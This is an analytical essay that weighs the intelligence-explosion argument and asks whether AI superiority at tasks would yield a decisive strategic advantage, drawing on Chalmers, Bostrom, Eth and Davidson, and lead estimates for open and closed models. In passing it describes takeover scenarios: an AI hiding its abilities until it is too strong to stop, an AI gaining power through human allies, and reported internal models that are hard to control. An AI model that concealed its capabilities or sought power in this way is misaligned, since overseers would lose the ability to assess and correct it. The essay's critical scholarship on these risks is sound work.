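The premises show that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) adds that if humans designed this machine, it could design one better than itself. This covers only one generation, and an explosion also requires the second machine to design a better third one, and so on, without the improvements shrinking too quickly.

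Suppose the first machine designs a second that is 10% more intelligent, the second designs a third that is 5% more intelligent than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine in this endless series is more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

The missing assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious objection to it, but thinks a 10% gain is more likely to lead to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. His evidence is that the fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. This evidence is weak because Turing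 worked when the easy ideas were still undiscovered.

### An explosion without "intelligence"

Good's definition is task-based, but the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests that a single quantity is growing. This is the same switch that Fods12 accuses Bostrom of making. Chalmers anticipates the problem and offers a second version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence:

1. There is a capacity *G* that amplifies itself. We can create systems with more of it than we have, and any increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*.
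2. A high enough level of *G* brings a high level of *H*, another capacity that we care about.

Conclusion: Unless something intervenes, both *G* and *H* will rise far above human levels.

*G* might be programming ability, for example, and *H* a particular kind of reasoning. If each system can create another with 10% more programming ability, the 49th generation will have more than 100 times as much as we do. Premise 1 only has to hold for as many generations as needed, not forever.

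This version avoids the charge of equivocation because *G* and *H* keep their meanings throughout. Chalmers lists capacities that people might care about, including doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world and being happy, and says that whether any of them would grow along with *G* is a substantive question. A defender who showed that programming ability would explode would still need evidence connecting it to the ability to take over the world before concluding that the latter would explode too.

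*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as doing well on benchmarks of AI research, from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow capabilities might accelerate without the broad ones.

Chalmers's partial answer is that *G* need only bring the ability to *build* systems with *H*. A brilliant programmer who is bad at strategy might still write a program that is good at it, just as AlphaGo's engineers built a better Go player than themselves. But the engineers could tell which version of AlphaGo was better by having the versions play each other. Genewein and colleagues think that self-improvement might stall without such tests, because nobody knows how to measure general ability quickly and reliably once it exceeds our own.

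Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People might decide not to build such systems or might stop others from building them, and an AI might decline to create its successor.

### How long each doubling takes

Economists replace the proportionality thesis with a number they can try to estimate. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine that AI has fully automated AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Progress then comes only from better software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data.

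They begin with a simple example in which one AI writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. The next doubling needs more papers because the easy ideas are gone. If it needs six, the two AIs take three months and progress slows down. If it needs three, they take a month and a half and progress speeds up.

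Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. One doubling of software therefore takes 1/*r* doublings of total effort, which multiplies the total by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. The effort needed for each successive doubling grows by the same factor. But the AI workforce has also doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes

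2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the last. Suppose the first one takes 12 months:

| *r* | First four doublings, in months | Time for five doublings (32-fold growth) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 31 years |

With *r* = 2, the doubling times add up to about 41 months, so in theory software improves infinitely within that time. With *r* = 1, growth is exponential. With *r* = 0.5, growth never stops but soon becomes too slow to notice.

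The formula assumes that twice as many AIs do twice as much useful research. If they sometimes duplicate each other's work, both explosions and slowdowns become milder.

### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can measure *r* for automated research yet, so researchers estimate it from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast human research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collect these estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

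| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The image recognition figure is among the most relevant to modern AI, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is a very rough estimate, calculated by dividing a 28% annual improvement by 7% annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson allow for improvements that these estimates miss and guess that *r* is currently between about 1 and 4.

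In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it rests on under-supported assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to overcome the case for scepticism. This is a fair criticism of Chalmers, whose main evidence for proportionality is the example of Turing. Eth and Davidson at least try to supply the missing evidence.

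The best-known reason to doubt sustained growth is that ideas get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues report that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But this doesn't imply that *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson put *r* for computing hardware at about 7 historically and about 5 for AI chips, though they suspect that both figures are too high. Hardware research got much harder, but each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of performance. The reason chips didn't improve explosively is that people did the research, and better chips don't increase the number of human researchers.

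The estimates for AI software are much less certain, because nobody knows how fast it improves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how much the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls each year, and they range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300. Its own best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Many calculations of *r* for language models assumed a factor of only 3, and correcting this would raise *r* several-fold.

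The same article gives a reason to lower it. Some improvements help much more when developers train larger models. In one experiment, a modern type of neural network was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type at a small scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale 30 times larger. Much of the measured progress in software may therefore have come from buying more chips rather than from more ideas. If so, progress would slow sharply if the hardware stayed fixed.

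### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also use chips to test their ideas. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of research at leading AI companies. Under a standard economic formula, eight times as many researchers with the same number of chips would then do only twice as much research (8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2). This cuts the relevant value of *r* to a third, so 1.4 becomes about 0.5. The adjustment puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, and it would change Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 to about 0.3 to 1.3.

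Other formulas cap the benefit of extra researchers. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes one in which software progress could become only about 30 times faster than today's, however many AI researchers there were and however capable they were. That cap would rule out infinite growth, but at that speed a decade of software progress at today's pace would still take only four months.

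Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If researchers learn to train the same model with half the computing, they can run twice as many tests on the same chips. They can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing. Automated researchers could check each experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.

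These replies are sound but incomplete, because some ideas work only in large models. Epoch AI's article quotes a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that experiments might also have to grow along with the best models, which would use up the savings. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the question by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers.

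### Tasks that resist automation

Most of these models treat AI researchers as interchangeable, so better software just means more of them. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably make little difference to the world. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly points out that the usual model implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

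Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks. Tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest. If AI can do a share *a* of the tasks, then even unlimited computing can't raise research output above

(1 ÷ (1 − *a*))<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>

times what the human researchers could produce alone. Here σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks, 370 times when it can do 90%, and 134,000 times when it can do 99%. It rises so steeply partly because people can concentrate on the few tasks that AI can't do.

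An explosion is therefore possible in this model even if AI never automates every task, as long as the share left to humans keeps shrinking quickly. But capability alone isn't enough, because a fixed number of chips has to cover all the tasks that AI takes over. Unless efficiency also improves, each task gets too little computing power.

Capability progress and efficiency progress each have their own *r*, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew values from the whole range of uncertainty. It occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

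Tadepalli's model covers only whether AI's thinking can replace human thinking fast enough, so the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and for training new models, and including these would lower the figure. But it also holds hardware fixed, while companies are still buying enormous numbers of chips.

### Doing research tasks and speeding up progress

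AI is getting better at the tasks that make up AI research. METR measures this by how long the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate take humans. According to Tadepalli, this length has doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks. At that rate, if models can complete two-hour tasks today, they would complete tasks of about 7 to 16 hours a year from now.

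We can't predict how much faster AI will improve just from knowing that it is superhuman at some research tasks. By Amdahl's law, a researcher who spends half the week writing code can work at most twice as fast if AI does all the coding, however difficult the coding was.

Progress can also speed up without continuing to accelerate. If AI cuts the time between doublings from 12 months to 6 and it stays there, progress has sped up once, whereas in an explosion the time would keep shrinking. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate is therefore good evidence of a speed-up, at least on well-specified tasks, but weak evidence of an explosion.

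Cunningham and colleagues define these ideas separately. AI research is *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Progress shows *self-sustaining acceleration* when AI can keep speeding it up without more people or chips. An *intelligence explosion* is growth to infinity in finite time. They say that Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from automatability, which doesn't follow if returns diminish or some other input runs short.

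They also estimate whether AI progress had reached self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026. They measure AI's ability with an index from Epoch AI and calculate that, for acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If these gains compound, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but self-sustaining acceleration would require it to become about 4 times as productive.

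By this estimate, AI was helping to improve AI, but not enough for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. They also see ample evidence that the gain per point is rising, so the loop could soon become self-sustaining.

### Limits far above human level

No real process grows to infinity. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence:

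| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy |
| Real time | Some experiments can't run faster than nature does |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance | Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits prediction and control |
| Computational complexity | Some problems quickly become impractical to solve exactly as they get larger |
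| Logic | No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish |

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal. For example, a problem that is impractical to solve exactly may have approximate solutions that are good enough.

The limits don't suggest that growth will stop near the human level either. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest possible intelligence. Eth and Davidson add that humans are probably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. They also estimate that a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations between birth and productive adulthood. In early 2025, companies were training AI with nearly 100 times as many operations, yet humans were still better at many things. If the estimate for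 the brain is roughly right, much more efficient ways of learning must be possible.

AlphaZero's training, which Genewein and colleagues count as a form of recursive improvement, shows that self-improvement can go far beyond human level and still be limited. AlphaZero didn't become infinitely good at chess, and it learned only to play board games.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson guesses that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone will produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will produce more than ten. According to a summary of the same work, the model is extremely basic and its specific numbers deserve little confidence.

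### How much growth the argument for catastrophe needs

A large enough lead can give an actor a decisive strategic advantage even if growth later stops, so the argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on infinite growth. It doesn't strictly depend on *r* being above 1 either, because the speed of the first doubling can matter just as much.

Suppose growth stops once software is 1,000 times as good as when AI took over the research, which takes about ten doublings. Using Eth and Davidson's formula, the time needed is:

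| *r* | If the first doubling takes 1 month | If the first doubling takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 53 years |
| 0.5 | 85 years | About 1,000 years |

If *r* = 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the explosion starts slowly and takes more than three years. If *r* = 0.7, progress slows from the beginning, but if the first doubling takes only a month, software still becomes about 30 times as good within a year. For anyone trying to keep control of AI, that year could be more dangerous than the first year of the slow explosion, when software only doubles.

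So the bridge premise could be the weaker claim that AI will improve AI far beyond human level before anyone else can catch up or respond. This is easier to defend than runaway growth without limit, but it depends on how much time the rest of the world has, which we can't infer from *r*.

If runaway growth made AI software 1,000 times as good in Eth and Davidson's sense, the same chips could do as much AI research as 1,000 times as many of the original AIs. That would not necessarily make an AI even twice as good at persuasion or weapons design. Genewein and colleagues think each equal step in ability might require multiplying effective computing power by the same factor. If every tenfold increase added one step, a thousandfold increase would add three. Three steps might take an AI from roughly matching human strategists to easily outwitting them, or they might make so little difference that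 only a careful test could detect it.

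## Whether superiority at tasks leads to decisive advantage

If every developer's AI improves at the same explosive pace, none of them gets ahead of the others. A decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for world domination, therefore takes more than growth. To get there from AI that surpasses humans at nearly every task, a defender of the argument for catastrophe needs four premises:

1. One project gets far ahead of all the others.
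2. Its lead lasts long enough to use.
3. Its superiority at tasks gives it power in the world.
4. The rest of the world can't stop it by joining forces.

Conclusion: The project, or its AI, gains a decisive strategic advantage.

Most task-based definitions supply none of these premises, because they compare a machine with humans rather than with other machines. KatjaGrace notes that AI could collectively far outdo the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, since different parties might control different copies, as usually happens with new technology. The argument also requires all four premises to be true. Someone who thinks each is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41%.

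### Bostrom's reasons

Bostrom's case for a large lead depends on how fast AI improves. He lists the gaps between leader and follower in six American–Soviet technology races, which range from one month for putting a person in space to 60 months for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within weeks, the leader would probably finish before a rival with a typical lag had started. If the change took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

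At intermediate speeds, the outcome depends heavily on whether progress accelerates. In one of Bostrom's examples, each project takes a year to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months early. After nine months, a project's AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and it reaches strong superintelligence in the next three. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower reaches the nine-month stage.

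Followers usually copy leaders, which tends to shrink a lead. Bostrom suggests that a follower in AI might instead fall too far behind to make sense of the leader's methods, much as a cyclist who drops too far behind another rider loses shelter from the wind. The leader could also stop information leaks or sabotage its rivals. An AI that did its own research would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire.

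Bostrom connects skill to power through six "superpowers" a superintelligence might have, such as hacking and technology research. He thinks a superintelligence with no machinery of its own could probably complete its secret preparations with the help of one cooperative person.

He gives two reasons why others might fail to unite. The AI might hide its abilities until it was too strong to stop, and rival states find it hard to trust each other with important technology. When Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defences with the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev thought it was a trick, because the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows.

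Much of this case depends on rivals noticing too late, which seems less likely now than when Bostrom wrote. In 2014, he thought intelligence agencies weren't looking very hard for promising AI projects. By 2026, members of the US Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

### One project against the world

The economist Robin Hanson rejects the idea that a small project could gain a large lead. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks, and expects machines to become better than people at nearly all of them. But if "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many things, he argues, no single improvement can raise all of it. He compares the opposite view to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging one and waving it about in the town square.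 Hanson thinks getting better at everything takes thousands of separate improvements, and he can't see how a small project would make them faster than the rest of the world combined.

Hanson uses a task-based definition to argue against a decisive lead. His argument is somewhat weaker now than in 2014, when he thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities and pictured it as a library of separate modules. Developers now train a single large network, so the discovery of a better training method can improve it at law, programming and mathematics together. Whoever makes the discovery still has to keep it from competitors, though, and Hanson points out that a project that shares nothing also earns nothing to pay for its growth.

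The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, estimates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. It would then be as productive as an ordinary organisation with a budget of $10 trillion. A company that already spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same level, so the growth of AI budgets has made his condition easier to meet.

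One reader replied that a project needn't outproduce the world, because it could take over the armed forces or steal what others make. Christiano answered that stealing works only if you are better at it than everyone else, and that governments would be more likely to seize the assets of a suddenly dominant company. But he agrees with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world.

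### The arithmetic of leads

Suppose that two projects follow the same path, and that AI's capability on some measure doubles every *D* months. A project that is *L* months ahead then leads by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>.

| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
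| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

If the doubling time falls from 12 months to 2, a six-month lead grows from a 1.4-fold advantage to an 8-fold one, even though the follower is still only six months behind. This is the best reason to think that runaway growth would produce a decisive advantage.

However, the lead may shrink as progress speeds up, because followers can also use AI to copy faster. If copying also becomes six times as fast, the six-month lead falls to one month and the leader is still only 1.4 times ahead. Anyone who predicts a widening gap has to explain why copying would speed up less than invention.

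Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain such an advantage even if progress were gradual, meaning something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A few months later he decided that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and he offered an improved version and revised his view in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

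Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. On METR's measure of task length, open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, and the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. By the formula, closed models led by a factor of 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or about 1.74. When the best closed model could do 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model could do tasks of about 7 hours.

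Open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones. Mozilla puts the doubling time for open-weight models at 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. The trends may well not continue, because it is easier to catch up with a leader than to overtake one.

### Why the ratio is not a ratio of power

A worker who can handle a 12-hour job alone doesn't have 1.74 times as much power as one who can handle a 7-hour job. The ratio also depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses an index on which the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on 3 December, 9% more than the 337 scored by the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. We can't infer who would win a conflict from either the 1.74 ratio or the 9% lead.

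The effect of a lead in task performance depends on what else a project needs and on where the thresholds are. If two countries can each build only one warship a year, an AI that produces eight times as many good designs may add very little to a navy. But a tiny difference in skill can be decisive if one country's AI can break a cipher that the other's narrowly fails to break, because the first country can then read all of the second's messages.

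### Leads in late 2026

Several researchers have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best public closed ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the gap in hacking. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of which have questions that developers can't see in advance.

| What the estimate covers | How far behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
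| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on the same day | 177 days | Raschka |
| Average on a general index in early 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

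The private benchmarks probably give the fairer picture, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. A model's lag also grows every day until someone releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

These figures measure the leader's lead over models that anyone can download, not its lead over its nearest competitor. According to Mozilla, the top four models on a widely used index on 1 September were closed and the next four were open-weight. A project with a decisive lead would also have to be far ahead of other closed models.

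The published figures leave out models that companies haven't released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. If a company finishes a model five months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after the release, the company's real lead over the public is eight months. With Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, an eight-month lead is a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.5 for a three-month lead. If the company never releases the model, nobody outside can measure the lead, and competitors can't learn from the model's answers.

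This makes a large lead over the public more plausible, but a similar lead over every other project needs different evidence, since at least two companies have such models. Mills also reports that the models have been hard to control in internal tests. A company can't rely on a model it can't control, so whether the company gains a lead and whether the AI itself could gain power are separate questions.

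The gap in computing power between the United States and China is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia.

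Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was only about three months behind the best public model. The comparison isn't exact, since one data centre doesn't represent a whole country and Chinese developers don't depend only on Huawei. But it suggests that a country's hardware can be more than ten times behind without its models being anywhere near ten times worse.

Hardware matters more once the models exist. If two countries had equally good models but the second had 14 times as much computing power, the second could run 14 times as many copies. A hardware lead should also last longer. An essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, and that rival states can match leading models within months. This seems right about methods, but chips are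 at least a partial bottleneck because a country can't copy a chip factory as quickly as a training method.

### Limits outside the AI

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many of the limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves. If so, even a large and lasting lead may bring little power. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it back, because earlier technology had already made them fast. The remaining parts are slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. People can also be slow to use the AI they already have. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In competitive fields such as law, improvements may cancel out, since neither side in a lawsuit gets closer to winning if both get an AI that writes better briefs.

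An AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design, but a highly capable one could also lobby officials, earn money or design factories. The AI Futures Project relies on this in its reply, and it expects adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces to be enough. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using AI. In a survey the group cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had also signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry has more barriers, especially where someone has to build robots and refit factories, but doesn't think they are insurmountable.

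This is a good answer to the claim that cautious hospitals and courts will set the pace, but it is less convincing as an argument that one project would gain a decisive advantage. A military that buys from four companies may gain an advantage over other countries, but it doesn't give any one of the companies an advantage over the other three. A company that uses AI to influence a government will meet competitors who are doing the same, so the defender also has to show that this company's AI would prevail.

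Some outside limits would also do little against an aggressor. Approval procedures slow a drug company because it has to obey the law and win customers, which an aggressor need not do. The newsletter essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Its argument about misuse rests instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. Shortages of chips, materials and time would still slow an attacker.

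Narayanan and Kapoor say the limits are outside AI systems and *should* be, so their position is partly a recommendation. A government that handed its weapons and factories over to AI would itself remove many of the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Conquest, the bomb and coalitions

The usual objection to treating the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a precedent for an AI takeover is that the Spanish had help from disease and local allies. In the comments under KatjaGrace's post, Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and ends up in charge.

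That is a fair reply, but it means the conquests show that an invader can exploit existing hatreds to keep people from uniting against it, not that superiority at most tasks brings power. The Spanish had better ships, steel and horses, but they depended on local people for food, porters and information, and their most destructive advantage was smallpox, which isn't a skill.

Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have got one, during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who proposed launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the government instead offered to give up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under international control, but Stalin refused because the Soviet Union would have been outvoted.

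The United States had a four-year lead in nuclear weapons from 1945 but did not come to dominate the world. One possible explanation is that it couldn't have, in which case superiority in one technology wasn't decisive. Another is that it could have but chose not to, in which case a human government showed restraint, which an AI might not do. One reader of KatjaGrace's post suggested that the United States would have refused a gamble with equal chances of supremacy and destruction, while an AI with unlimited ambitions might accept it. There is no way to test which explanation is right, so neither side of the debate should rely heavily on this case.

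*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". But a military advantage like the one nuclear weapons gave the United States in 1945 falls short of what Bostrom means by "decisive". The wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, because it may require safety from every present and future attack. Aschenbrenner also thinks China could catch up unless American AI laboratories greatly improve their security, which is a reason to doubt that the lead would last.

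How much a coalition can do depends on whether its members' strengths add up. Suppose a leader does AI research 1.4 times as fast as each of its rivals. If the rivals' work adds up, two of them can overtake the leader by sharing everything they learn. If the leader is 8 times as fast, nine rivals are needed. Chips, money and soldiers add up well, but strategic insight may not. For example, Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves.

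Rivals also need to act in time. The more clearly they expect a lead to become decisive, the stronger their reason to form alliances, steal the technology or attack before that happens. Christiano expects wartime alliances to share technology until only a handful of competing factions are left. That world could be very dangerous, but no faction would have a decisive strategic advantage.

### What each definition leaves to argue

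Definitions of advanced AI differ in how much of the step to decisive advantage they already contain.

| Definition | What it already includes | What the defender still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's definition of AGI | Superiority at most paid work | All four premises |
| Bostrom's speed superintelligence | Human-like thought, done much faster | All four premises |
| Bostrom's main definition of superintelligence | Great superiority to humans in virtually all domains, probably including strategy and weapons research | A large lead over other AI, its duration, most of the link to power, and the failure of coalitions |
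| Carlsmith's advanced capability | Superiority to the best humans at tasks that bring significant power | The same lead, duration and failure of coalitions, and the step from significant power to domination |
| Bostrom's superpowers | At a strategic task, superiority to the rest of civilisation combined | That the lead lasts, and that the holder has the resources to use it |
| AI capable of disempowering humanity | Roughly the conclusion itself | That anyone can build it |

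Whether superiority at a task gives an AI a decisive advantage depends mostly on whether the AI is superior only to humans or also to other AIs. Twenty companies could meet Bostrom's main definition in the same week, because each company's AI has to outdo only humans. At most one of them could have an AI with the hacking superpower, because that AI also has to outdo everyone else's AI. By definition, it has a large lead in hacking, and all other hackers and their machines combined would still be worse at it. But they could cut its power supply or outnumber it in soldiers, so even this definition doesn't guarantee world domination.

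AI's record in chess, Go and mathematics is evidence that machines can surpass humans, which is what Bostrom's main definition requires. The superpowers require one machine to surpass all the others, and this record doesn't support that claim. To support it, a defender would have to point to a project whose lead over its closest competitor, including unreleased models, was growing faster than the competitor could copy its advances.
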